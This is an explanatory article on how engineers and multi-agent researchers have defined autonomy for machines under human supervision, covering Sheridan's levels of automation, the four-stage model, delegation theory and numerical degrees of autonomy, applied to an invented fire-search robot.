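# What "autonomy" means for an artificial agent supervised by a human operator

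## Supervisory control and why autonomy is hard to define within it

An artificial agent is a machine or program that senses its situation, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. Planetary rovers, aircraft autopilots and software assistants are examples. People commonly call such an agent autonomous when it acts by itself, but many agents have a human operator who gives them goals, watches them and can step in. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. They have disagreed since the 1970s about what autonomy means for a machine under supervision. One early proposal from that decade ranked the division of decisions between human and computer on a ten-level scale.

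### A machine that works alone for short periods

Supervisory control began as a way to deal with signal delay. An operator who steers a distant machine by hand corrects its course from a picture that is already out of date. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Thomas Sheridan writes that continuous force feedback to the operator's hand also makes the motion unstable when it arrives late. Operators can cope by moving a little, stopping, and waiting for an updated picture, but this is slow. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that the human should set intermediate goals and leave the remote machine to reach them. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (2018), Abbink, Carlson and colleagues count this proposal among the most influential ideas in the study of humans and robots.

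Communication delay still strongly influences how people control a distant robot. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from space. A German robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993 had a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, too long for force feedback to the ground. A later German arm on the International Space Station had a direct link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, so its operator could move it by hand and feel what it touched. Signals to the Mars rovers take minutes, so operators define the goal of a movement and the rover uses its own sensors to get there.

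Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, defined supervisory control in terms of a device with sensors, a computer, and actuators, the motors and other parts that move it. The device can make decisions and control itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. The definition was a compromise with the technology of the time. Divers were reaching depths at which their work became too dangerous, but nobody knew how to build an undersea robot that needed no human.

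A program for removing a nut from a bolt shows how little autonomy the definition requires. It ran on a manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Brooks and Sheridan described in *Superman* (1979). The operator guides the arm to the nut and stores the position. The computer then closes the jaws, turns them through 180 degrees and pulls. If the arm meets more resistance than a preset limit, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm moves back, lets go and starts another turn. If it meets less, the nut is free and the computer returns control to the operator. The machine decides from its own sensor reading, without human involvement, whether the nut is free, but it does so for only one nut and for perhaps a minute.

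Brooks and Sheridan also timed people on six jobs, including fetching a tool, opening a valve and digging, under manual and supervisory control. Even with good visibility and no delay, supervisory control could improve on every manual method except one, in which the operator moved a replica of the arm and felt the forces on the arm. So supervisory control is useful for more than long-distance work, and Sheridan notes that the supervised machine need not be remote. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor plans the work, teaches it to a subordinate, checks and corrects it, and otherwise trusts the subordinate to do it.

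Teleoperation, in the narrow sense, means that the human steers the machine's movements directly, which puts it at the opposite end of the spectrum from supervisory control. Sheridan uses the word more broadly, for any extension of a person's senses and hands to a distant place, which includes supervised robots. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing autonomy.

### What the operator does

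Sheridan and Verplank gave the operator four roles. In planning, the operator looks things up in the computer's memory or tries out an action on a model before using the real machine. In ordering, the operator tells the machine what to do, either in symbols, such as typed commands and dedicated buttons, or by analogy, such as pushing a joystick the way the arm should go. In monitoring, the operator watches the displays and adjusts the computer's settings while the machine acts. In intervening, the operator interrupts the machine to take direct manual control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined supervisory control entirely by what the human does: initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that are otherwise automatic.

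Intervening is the supervisory role that bears most directly on autonomy, since an agent whose operator can always break in never acts entirely independently. The operator's intervention may or may not improve the work. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four unknown tunnel systems. Each person watched the same recorded run on each map and could intervene once by placing a waypoint (a target position for the robot to drive to). The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered afterwards.

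The 11 novices stepped in earlier than everyone else, often as soon as the robot stalled, while people who knew robots gave it time to free itself and got better results. The robot covered significantly more ground than it did alone after experienced or intermediate participants intervened, but not after novices did. Yet the novices were as confident in their interventions as the experienced participants. On one map the robot did better alone than with human help. It ran into trouble there only near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and few participants noticed.

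Only five participants counted as experienced, and the analysis appears to treat the 108 trials as independent even though each person completed four of them. Both problems make the group differences less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. Still, the robot did better alone on one map, which is a useful counterexample to the assumption that a supervised machine always benefits from its supervisor. Most participants preferred the robot to request help rather than having to notice when it needed help.

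### Sharing control and trading it

In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, a human and a computer share control when both work on a task at the same time, and trade control when they take turns. For example, when a manipulator arm carries a cup of liquid under shared control, the computer keeps the hand level while the operator moves the arm. Under traded control, the operator hands over the whole job and takes control back when the job is finished or something goes wrong. A computer that shares control can relieve the operator of some effort or extend what the operator can do. Under traded control, it may replace the operator or serve as a backup in case the operator fails.

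Trading control causes problems at the moment of handover. When an operator took over the arm that Brooks and Sheridan built, the control handle and the arm were usually in different positions, and the system had to correct the mismatch before manual work could continue. The human has to catch up in a similar way. Abbink and colleagues note that pilots still rely too much on automation, lose practice, and lose track of the situation they may suddenly have to take charge of, all problems that aviation researchers identified decades ago. Abbink and colleagues hoped that shared control would ease these problems, but conceded that solid evidence for this was lacking. Their definition of shared control is stricter than the one from 1978. It requires the human and robot to act together, in the same cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances.

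Defining autonomy as acting alone is a problem when control is shared. An observer can tell at any moment whether a machine under traded control is acting alone, but a machine under shared control never is, however much of the work it does. By that definition, the computer that keeps the cup level would have no autonomy. Later researchers approached this problem through authority, which is one party's right to control a resource such as the steering.

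### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the human's position relative to the loop, the repeating cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine performs the function entirely by itself, while someone watches and can intervene if it fails. With the human out of the loop, the machine performs the function by itself and nobody can intervene.

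*Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) uses two air-defence weapons to illustrate the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The Patriot missile system selects a target according to rules set by humans but does not engage until its operator confirms, so the operator is in the loop. Once switched on, the Phalanx naval gun finds, tracks and fires at incoming threats while a supervisor watches with an abort button, so the supervisor is on the loop.

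The boundaries between having a human in, on and out of the loop are less firm than these terms suggest. Scharre and Horowitz call a machine fully autonomous when humans *cannot* intervene. Nahavandi also calls a machine fully autonomous when its supervisor *allows* it to carry out a function entirely on its own. If the supervisor of a Phalanx gun decided not to use the abort button, the gun would be fully autonomous by Nahavandi's definition but only supervised by Scharre and Horowitz's, although its behavior would be the same under either definition.

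Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three things that people mean by autonomy: the human's place in the loop, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision the machine makes. They point out that the three vary independently. A toaster and a land mine are both very simple devices that run with the human out of the loop, but the mine is much more dangerous because of its task. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, may be autonomous about steering and braking while its passenger still chooses the destination.

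### The problem as it stood in 2008

Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) reviewed research on supervised vehicles in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* and found no universal definition of autonomy. Some researchers treated autonomy as a relation, in which an agent X is autonomous with respect to another party Z about a goal G. For a physical machine under a human operator, others defined it as the ability to act alone and minimize the need for supervision. In one design, autonomy consisted of permissions, which the operator set by writing rules for what the agent might do, such as a rule that it must consult the operator about where to land in a medical emergency.

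Mercier and colleagues explain why the word "autonomy" cannot be reserved for agents that need nobody. Such an agent still has an operator but makes no use of the relationship. Pure autonomy is therefore a limiting case of supervision, and a definition that covers only this case cannot describe or compare the machines that people actually supervise. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, compares autonomy to human rationality, which is always bounded.

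The limiting case matters in practice because communication links fail. Brooks and Sheridan had already tied how much autonomy an undersea vehicle needs to the quality of its connection. With an instantaneous link it needs very little, perhaps a routine for fetching tools. If the picture or the control signal drops out, it must be able to carry on, stop, or return to the surface by itself. Mercier and colleagues likewise wanted their vehicles to be able to complete a mission without the operator, while leaving the operator free to intervene at any stage. They also thought most designs neglected operator error. An agent that accepts every human input may follow an order that is impossible or that breaks a safety rule. Questioning such an order would make the agent more autonomous by some definitions, and might make the mission safer.

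Any definition that is to work for supervised agents therefore has to answer four questions.

- Autonomous from whom? The operator is the usual answer, but an agent can also depend on other agents, on its designers, or on the institutions whose procedures it must follow.
- About what? An agent may be free to choose its route and have no say over its destination.
- For how long? The definition of 1978 speaks of short periods, which could mean the seconds it takes to turn a nut or a rover's whole working day.
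- By ability or by permission? What an agent can do without help and what its operator lets it do without asking are separate facts, and either can change while the other stays the same.

### A robot that looks for fires

Mercier and colleagues planned to test their ideas on a ground vehicle that searches for fires around a factory. A slightly altered version of their scenario shows how definitions of autonomy differ. The operator is far away and cannot see the robot or the site directly. The ground near the factory is mapped, but the area beyond it is poorly mapped and has only a few narrow ways in. Fires may spread and block a known path, and the radio link is unreliable.

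The robot follows routes across the mapped ground alone. Before it enters the unmapped area, it sends the operator a request and waits for an answer. When its battery runs low, it returns to base without an order. It can work unattended for 8 minutes, then needs 2 minutes of the operator's attention before it can continue. These numbers are invented for illustration.

While the radio link holds, the operator is on the loop as the robot follows its route, and in the loop at the edge of the unmapped area. If the link fails, the operator is out of the loop, though nobody has decided to give the robot more freedom. Suppose the link fails just as the robot reaches the edge. Its motors, sensors and navigation software can still take it inside, but it can't receive permission, so it waits. If autonomy means ability, the robot has as much as before, but if it means permission, the robot has none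 when it comes to entering the area. When the battery runs low, the robot drives home independently of the operator, who may not know about it, but it is following a rule that its designers wrote before the mission.

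## Autonomy as a level of automation, 1978 to 2000

Engineers in 1978 could not build a fully autonomous undersea robot, so Sheridan and Verplank looked for ways to automate part of the work under human supervision. Fixed automation could handle jobs that are the same every time, but many undersea jobs vary. For those, they recommended adding modest computer aids to vehicles that people already steered remotely, and leaving at least the higher-level planning and decisions to the operator. They expected computers to take over more functions in the long run and the operator's remaining functions to become more demanding.

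In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan recalls a popular notion of the time that systems were either automated or not. Designers often divided work the same way, as Inagaki (2003) describes in *Adaptive Automation*. One method used a list, edited by Paul Fitts in 1951, of what humans and machines each did better. On that list, humans were better at improvising, perceiving patterns and exercising judgment, while machines were better at repetitive work and quick responses. The designer permanently assigned each function to the better performer. Inagaki objects that the better performer can change during the job, for example when a human operator gets tired.

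A level of automation is a step on a ranked scale that describes how a human and a computer divide a decision or action. With such a scale, engineers could describe functions shared between the two.

### The ten levels

The table below paraphrases the simplified version of the scale that Sheridan published in 1992.

| Level | How human and computer divide the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything, without the computer's help. |
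| 2 | The computer lists all the options. |
| 3 | The computer shortens the list to a few. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the human says yes. |
| 6 | The computer carries out its recommendation unless the human says no in time. |
| 7 | The computer acts, and always tells the human afterwards. |
| 8 | The computer acts, and tells the human only on request. |
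| 9 | The computer acts, and chooses whether to tell the human. |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the human. |

At levels 2 to 4, the computer supplies options, and the human makes the choice and acts on it. At level 5, the computer can also carry out the choice, but only if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead if the human does not respond. Inagaki places the limit of the human's final authority between levels 5 and 6.

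The difference matters especially for a robot on an unreliable radio link. If the link fails, a robot at level 5 keeps waiting for approval, but a robot at level 6 goes ahead when the veto period ends, even if its proposal never reached the operator. The scale also sets no minimum veto period. If the period is shorter than a signal's round trip between the robot and the operator, any veto will arrive too late.

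In the original 1978 table, Sheridan and Verplank put the human's functions in one column and the computer's in another, and linked them with arrows to model the whole workflow. At level 5, for example, the computer finds the options and selects one, the human approves it, and the computer starts the action. Later versions kept the short descriptions but dropped the columns and arrows. Without them, the levels look like increasing amounts of a single quantity. The columns and arrows made it clearer that each level is a different sequence of exchanges between the human and the computer, and that the human still has specific work to do at most levels.

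### Four stages instead of one decision

The ten levels mostly concern choosing an action and carrying it out. A computer can also help earlier, by collecting information and working out what it means. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore rated these four stages separately, each on a range from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have a different level at each stage. Inagaki gives examples of all four.

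- **Acquiring information.** Radar collects data and displays them. With more automation, the computer also highlights some data or filters them. If an engine catches fire during take-off, some aircraft hold back the fire bell until they have climbed to about 400 feet, so that it doesn't distract the pilots at a critical moment.
- **Analysing it.** A laptop predicts how long its battery will last, and a cockpit display marks the point where the aircraft should begin its descent.
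- **Deciding.** When two aircraft are on course to collide, a warning system tells the pilots to climb or descend. Inagaki puts this advice at level 4, because pilots may disregard it if they are sure that it is wrong.
- **Acting.** A photocopier can copy, sort and staple by itself, or leave the sorting and stapling to the user.

The collision warning shows why separate ratings are useful. The computer gathers the data, predicts the collision and selects a maneuver, but it cannot move the aircraft. A single rating of level 4 captures the advice but not how completely the computer has taken over sensing and prediction.

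A committee of the US National Research Council applied the same distinction to future air traffic control. In Sheridan's account, which Inagaki quotes, the committee favored a high level of automation for acquiring and analyzing information. Human controllers would make most decisions, and pilots would carry them out, largely through their autopilots. For the decision stage, the committee recommended high automation for low-risk functions and low automation for high-risk ones.

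Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each proposed level of automation mainly by its effects on the human, such as complacency, loss of skill or lower workload. Designers would then consider other criteria, including the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. If the level failed on either count, they could try a different one.

### Coding the fire-search robot

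Coding the robot that looks for fires requires some more invented details. When a fire blocks a path on mapped ground, the robot plans a detour, takes it and reports the change afterwards. At the edge of the unmapped area, it proposes one way in. Its software marks hot spots on a map, but the operator examines the images, decides which hot spots are fires and calls the fire crew. The robot reports to the operator when it returns to base because its battery is low.

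| Task | Ten-level scale | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a detour on mapped ground | 7 | High | High | High | High |
| Entering the unmapped area | 5 | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Responding to a fire | 1, at the nearest | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Returning on a low battery | 7 | High | High | High | High |

The robot operates at three levels of the ten-level scale during one mission. Its ratings also differ from stage to stage within a task. When it enters the unmapped area, the robot does all the sensing and driving, but it shares the analysis with the operator, who judges whether the proposed entrance looks safe. The operator also makes the final decision.

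Responding to a fire fits the ten-level scale badly. At level 1 the human works without help, but here the robot found the hot spot. At level 2 the computer lists possible actions, which the robot doesn't do. The case fits the stage model easily, because that model classifies help with sensing and analysis separately.

Neither scheme assigns a level to the robot as a whole, and an average of its task levels would describe none of the tasks. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help run computer services, bases a system's level on the strongest behavior it performs without a new human decision. Under this rule the robot would be at level 7, because it takes detours and drives home without asking. That would be useful for knowing the most the robot might do unprompted, but it would not show that the robot stops at the unmapped area to ask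 permission.

Rating each task separately avoids the problem. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers will give to AI, assigns each task one level on a single five-level scale. It rejects the four-stage model because one number per task is easier to compare across very different kinds of work. The result would still be awkward for the fire-search robot, because the response to a fire would look almost entirely manual.

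### What a level leaves out

Even for a single task, a level of automation is a poor measure of autonomy, because the scale combines who decides with who receives information. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer makes the same decision and takes the same action, and the levels differ only in what the human learns about it. If the operator told the robot to report its detours only on request, the robot would move from level 7 to level 8 while driving exactly as before.

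Combining them is reasonable if the scale measures supervision. A machine that reports less leaves its operator with less control, because an operator can't correct an action they never hear about. The case is weaker if the scale measures the agent's independence, since a robot whose transmitter breaks reports less but gains no freedom of action.

A robot that tries to report and fails is also difficult to place on the scale. Suppose the fire-search robot heads home on a low battery and sends its report, but the link is down. Level 7 does not fit, because it requires the human to receive the information. Levels 8 and 9 do not fit either, because at level 8 the human chooses whether to ask for the information, and at level 9 the computer chooses whether to give it.

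At level 10 the computer ignores the human, so a machine at that level is outside supervisory control. Level 10 is useful as the end of the scale but not as a definition of autonomy for supervised agents. The levels just below it also describe supervision incompletely, because they don't specify whether the human can stop an action that has already begun. For example, two robots may both act first and report afterwards, even though only one has a stop command.

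The levels also don't measure how hard the task is, where the agent performs it or how long it can work unattended. The fire-search robot is at level 7 whether its detour crosses an empty car park or passes between burning buildings, and whether it can work unattended for 8 minutes or 8 hours. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off, and shows what it has done only when someone checks the display, is at level 8. If the levels are read as a ranking of autonomy, the thermostat ranks above a planetary rover at level 5, which proposes each drive and waits for approval.

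The levels also do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Kaber, a human-factors researcher, lists this among the conceptual criticisms in an article on levels of automation. If the operator approves an entrance that the robot proposed from a faulty sensor reading, level 5 correctly describes the approval but doesn't establish who should be held responsible for any damage.

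Experts can also disagree about which level applies. One system for combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and pulls up. Inagaki puts this system at level 6, while Parasuraman and colleagues put it at level 7. Both choices are defensible. The warning gives the pilot a limited time to respond, much like the veto period at level 6. But the pilot can prevent the computer from intervening only by pulling up forcefully enough first, which is different from vetoing the intervention.

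Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects more broadly that on a single scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman instead puts the two on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control because no one has time to intervene. Playing the piano has high human control and low automation. A surgical robot can have high levels of both, since its automation lets a surgeon make more precise incisions.

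A defender of levels could reply that surgery with the robot involves two functions. The surgeon decides where to cut, at a low level of automation, and the machine refines the movement, at a high level. This reply is sound, but it works only when the designer rates the functions separately, because one overall level for the robot would still be misleading.

Shneiderman also thinks that full automation remained the underlying goal of the four-stage model. This seems unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, whose criteria can count against raising the level of automation as well as for it.

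### A design aid that became a definition

Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation, but many later writers call them levels of autonomy. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a survey of underwater and aerial vehicles, presents the "Sheridan Scale for Autonomy". *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) likewise treats the 2000 model as a framework for levels of autonomy. In a 2000 remark quoted by Shneiderman, Sheridan was surprised that readers had taken the scale's descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

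Much of the criticism above concerns a use that Sheridan and Verplank did not intend for their scale. They proposed it in 1978 to show that there were possibilities between manual control and full automation. Some critics faulted the original work for failing to guide system design, but Sheridan writes in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that it was never meant to. Parasuraman and colleagues did intend their 2000 model to help designers. They offered it as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far, but wrote that it does not prescribe what to automate.

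Those two aims are compatible, because a designer can apply the model's criteria and still have a choice to make. Inagaki describes a computer simulation in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant after a steam generator tube rupture. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, but level 7 put the least mental workload on the operator. A designer could use these results to weigh speed against workload, but would still have to decide which mattered more.

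This defense does not help people who use a level to express how autonomous an agent is. The scale measures only the agent's independence from its human operator, and only on the task chosen by whoever assigns the level. It doesn't include duration. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what the agent is permitted to do but not what it is able to do.

An agent's level can also stay the same while its abilities grow. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* gives the example of a diagnostic program that may read data from a computer service but not change anything. If the program learns to choose its own queries, it becomes more capable but still has no authority to repair the faults it finds.

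## Autonomy as a relation between agents, 1995 to 2007

A level of automation always involves just two parties, a human and a computer. A supervised robot also depends on other things, such as a charging station, a map that someone else keeps up to date, or a second robot that relays its radio signals. In the 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems (groups of programs or robots that work alongside one another) looked for a definition of autonomy that also covered these dependencies. An agent in such a system often takes its instructions from other agents, and the human user may be far removed from it.

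### From whom, and about what

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is relational, meaning that an agent is always autonomous from something. He developed the theory with Rino Falcone in *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (2003) and *Founding Autonomy* (2004). Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, reports that they express the relation as a triplet (X, Y, B), in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y with respect to goal B. *Founding Autonomy* also covers the resources X needs to reach the goal, and X depends on Y for any resource it can't get without Y.

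By this definition, a description of a robot as autonomous is incomplete unless it includes whom or what the robot is autonomous from, and about what. The robot that looks for fires is autonomous from its operator about finding a route across mapped ground. It depends on the operator for permission to enter the unmapped area, and on the charging station for energy. Both dependencies remain if the radio link fails, even though nobody is controlling the robot then.

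Castelfranchi and Falcone also hold that joining a group can reduce an agent's autonomy or increase it. Suppose a robot gets a partner that relays its radio signals. The robot now has to stay within range of the partner, which restricts its choice of route, but it can work in places where it previously lost contact. A scale on which more help always means less autonomy would leave out this gain.

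An agent can also be autonomous from its environment. If a machine turns away from every hot object, the heat determines what it does. A robot that first checks its map can approach one hot spot as a possible fire and ignore another as a known boiler. The same stimulus leads to different actions because the robot's response depends on its beliefs and goals. Castelfranchi called this autonomy from stimuli and treated autonomy from other agents separately.

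Autonomy from others can be executive or motivational. An agent with executive autonomy chooses how to pursue a goal that someone else has set, while an agent with motivational autonomy chooses its own goals. The fire-search robot has executive autonomy when it plans a detour, but it has no motivational autonomy over whether to look for fires, because it can't decide to do something else.

Castelfranchi described a "double filter" that protects an agent with motivational autonomy from outside influence. The agent checks incoming information for relevance and credibility before believing it. It takes on another agent's goal only if doing so serves a goal of its own. Others can therefore change its goals only indirectly, by changing what it believes. Promises and threats don't directly change beliefs. For example, paying someone may get them to say that a roof is safe, but the payment won't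 make them believe it.

### How much an order leaves open

Most supervised machines get their goals from a person, so their autonomy depends largely on how that person hands over the work. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) analyzed this handover between a client, who delegates a task, and a contractor, who takes it on.

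In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely. An operator might send the robot twelve waypoints to visit in a fixed order. In open delegation, the client specifies only a result, such as finding any fires north of the factory, and the contractor works out a plan. The client can also let the contractor decide whether to act at all, as in "go inside if it seems worthwhile". Falcone and Castelfranchi use the term "discretion" for the decisions that the client leaves to the contractor.

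They think some openness is unavoidable. A client often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge needed to specify every step, and even a contractor with a complete plan has to monitor and adapt its own movements. For example, an operator who can't see the site may set twelve exact waypoints that are of little use because a wall has fallen across the path between the third and the fourth.

The 1999 work divides autonomy more finely than Castelfranchi had in 1995. Executive autonomy now means only carrying out a fully specified plan, while choosing the plan is planning autonomy and having goals of one's own is goal autonomy. Falcone and Castelfranchi leave goal autonomy aside and list what makes a contractor more autonomous from its client about a given task:

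- The client specifies less of the task.
- The client hands over more of the checking, or gives it up.
- The client leaves more decisions to the contractor.

Checking means finding out whether an action succeeded. The client can do it, ask the contractor or a third agent to do it, or skip it. Suppose two operators give identical robots the same open order, but only one demands a photograph from every stop. By this definition, the robot that doesn't have to send photographs is more autonomous, even if the two behave identically otherwise. Levels 7 to 9 of the ten-level scale have a similar problem, because a change in reporting changes the level. The result is easier to defend here because autonomy is defined as a relation between agents, which can change when only one of them does.

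A contractor can also depart from the client's request in order to help. If the operator asks a robot for a picture of a warehouse roof from the east, the robot gives literal help by taking that picture. In "overhelp", it also photographs the shed next door. In critical help, it photographs the roof from the west because smoke hides the eastern side. In "hyper-critical" help, it skips the picture and warns the operator that fire is approaching the crew's vehicle.

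Such initiative causes conflicts even when the agent has no purposes of its own. The change may interfere with other agents' parts of the plan, the client may know that it won't work, or the client may think the agent had no right to make it. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept this drawback: an agent that can solve problems and choose between plans obeys less promptly and is more likely to do something its client didn't expect. Their theory also lets an agent do less than the client expected if it lacks the competence. In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) designed an experiment on this kind of self-assessment, in which a robot learns how far to trust its own reading of a user as the robot's abilities degrade.

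### A share in the decision

The theory of delegation orders cases from less to more autonomy without giving them numbers. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin, at the University of Texas at Austin, defined autonomy as a quantity. *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber and Martin, 2002) defines an agent's degree of autonomy about a goal as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent. Barber and Martin note that no agent is free from every kind of intervention, since others can change its environment, influence its beliefs, or help decide which goals and subgoals it pursues. Their definition counts only intervention in those decisions.

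Barber and Martin apply this to the old dispute over whether a thermostat is autonomous. A thermostat is autonomous about keeping a room within a temperature range, because it does this by itself, but not about choosing the temperature, because somebody else does that. Any remaining disagreement is about which of these two goals matters more.

Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, represent each arrangement as three sets (D, G, C). D contains the agents that decide, G the goals they decide about, and C the agents that must carry out the decisions. In a 2002 presentation, Barber, Martin and Graser place the arrangements on a line from 0 to 1. A command-driven agent, which belongs to C but not D, is at 0, an agent that decides alone is at 1, and agents that decide by consensus are in between.

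In the 2006 experiments every member of D has an equal part in the decision. The natural number for an agent that shares a decision is therefore

degree of autonomy = 1/n,

where n is the number of agents in D. An agent that decides with one other has a degree of 1/2, and an agent that decides with three others has a degree of 1/4. The table applies this to the fire-search robot. It adds one new goal, searching a list of buildings in an order that the operator has fixed.

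| Goal (G) | Who decides (D) | Who carries it out (C) | Robot's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round a blocked path | Robot | Robot | 1 |
| Entering the unmapped area | Robot and operator | Robot | 1/2, if they are equals |
| Searching buildings in a fixed order | Operator | Robot | 0 |
| Putting out a fire | Operator | Fire crew | None, as the robot is in neither set |

The number for entering the unmapped area is the doubtful one, because the robot and the operator are not equals in that decision. The robot proposes an entrance and the operator accepts or rejects it, but the robot can't make the operator agree. Barber and Martin's fuller representation allows decision-makers to differ in strength, but Martin and Barber leave veto power and requirements for a supervisor's approval to future work. Both are central to supervisory control, so the simple formula fits a team of equals better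 than a robot and its operator.

In the last row, the robot influences the operator's beliefs by finding the fire, but it takes no part in deciding how to fight it. Barber and Martin classify influencing beliefs separately from taking part in a decision, which is an advantage over a single scale.

Martin and Barber's decision to leave out influence over beliefs is harder to accept when the operator is influencing the robot. Suppose the operator wants the robot to use the northern entrance and marks the southern one as blocked on their shared map. The robot then chooses the northern entrance by itself, so its degree of autonomy is still 1. Martin and Barber reply that an agent has to interpret whatever information it receives, so such influence affects autonomy only indirectly. This is a good reply for an agent that can check the map against its own camera. But a robot that believes every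 entry on the map has no filter of the kind Castelfranchi described, so the operator can control it as effectively by changing the map as by giving an order.

Martin and Barber built agents that could switch between arrangements while they worked. In their experiments, no single arrangement was best in every situation, and agents that adapted to changes could do significantly better than those with a fixed or random one. Agents that were fully capable of deciding alone sometimes did better by giving up control. The agents all had the same abilities and expertise, which limits what the result shows about a human and a robot. Switching could also let an agent that loses contact while waiting for orders eventually take the initiative. At the edge of the unmapped area, this would move the fire-search robot from 1/2 to 1 without improving its sensors or motors.

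The degree also doesn't show which other party limits the agent. An agent that shares control equally with the operator has the same degree, 1/2, as one that shares it equally with another robot. *Quantifying Relative Autonomy in Multi-agent Interaction* (Brainov and Hexmoor, 2001) separates the parties. According to *Autonomy* (Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, 2003), the proposal distinguishes autonomy from the user, autonomy from the environment, and group autonomy, which is freedom from interference by other agents. Autonomy from the environment varies with how predictable the environment is.

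A simple count, which is not Brainov and Hexmoor's own formula, shows why the separation matters. Suppose the fire-search robot makes 20 route choices. The operator overrules one, and a second robot in a narrow passage forces it to change six. If autonomy from a party is the share of choices that party leaves unchanged, the robot's autonomy is 0.95 from the operator (19/20) and 0.7 from the other robot (14/20). To make the robot more independent, the operator would do better to improve coordination between the two robots than to intervene less.

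A more recent attempt returns to the supervising human. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) gives an agent four scores relative to its human supervisor. They measure how independently it forms beliefs (epistemic autonomy), how far it acts outside human approval (executive autonomy), how far its objective diverges from the human's (evaluative autonomy), and how often it starts unsupervised exchanges with other agents (social autonomy). The analysis then multiplies two of them:

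compound autonomy = executive autonomy × epistemic autonomy.

If the fire-search robot scored 0.8 for executive autonomy and 0.5 for epistemic autonomy, its compound autonomy would be their product, 0.4. If the operator then got a better display of the robot's beliefs, the epistemic score might fall to 0.1, because it depends partly on how predictable those beliefs are. Compound autonomy would then fall to 0.08. The robot would still take as many actions without approval as before. The product may be a reasonable measure of how hard an agent is to oversee, but it mixes the agent's freedom to act with the supervisor's knowledge.

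### Obedience and agreement

A theory of autonomy between agents ought to distinguish a robot that agrees to a request from one that accepts every valid command. Suppose one robot of each kind is asked to search a warehouse, and both go. Before agreeing, the first robot compared the request with its battery level, its map and its aim of finding fires, and it would have refused if they had conflicted.

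The triplet alone doesn't distinguish the two robots, because both received the goal from the operator and both can reach it without help. Falcone and Castelfranchi's account of explicit delegation doesn't distinguish them either, because it covers a contractor's response to either a request or an order. In both cases, once the contractor has accepted, client and contractor share the beliefs that the contractor can do the task, intends to do it, and is committed to the client to do it.

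The two robots differ internally, since only the second has a filter on goals, which is Castelfranchi's second filter. So the relational view can distinguish obedience from agreement, but only with facts about how the agent works as well as facts about who gave what to whom.

An observer who can't inspect the software could test both robots with a request that conflicts with their aims, such as an order to drive into a collapsed building. The first would go in and the second would refuse. But a refusal isn't conclusive, because the designers might have written a rule against entering collapsed buildings. The triplet can describe this case because Y can be the designers instead of the operator. A robot with such a rule is autonomous from its operator about entering the building, but not from its designers.

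Barber and Martin's sets come closer to marking the difference, because they put an agent that helps reach a decision in D and one that only obeys in C. Barber and Martin note that an agent with authority can assign a goal without having to convince anyone. But the members of C have already committed to accept assignments, as an employee does on signing a contract, and are penalized if they refuse. A robot whose designers built in the commitment would also be in C, even though it never chose to make it.

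The evaluative score in *The Accountability Horizon* does worst on this test. It measures divergence from the human's objective, so a robot that reached the same objective by its own reasoning would score as low as one that merely obeyed.

### Agents that generate their own goals

Luck and colleagues define an autonomous agent as one that can generate its own goals, choose between them, and adopt other agents' goals when this serves its own ends. Their definition is based on the agent's ability to choose, which distinguishes agreement from obedience.

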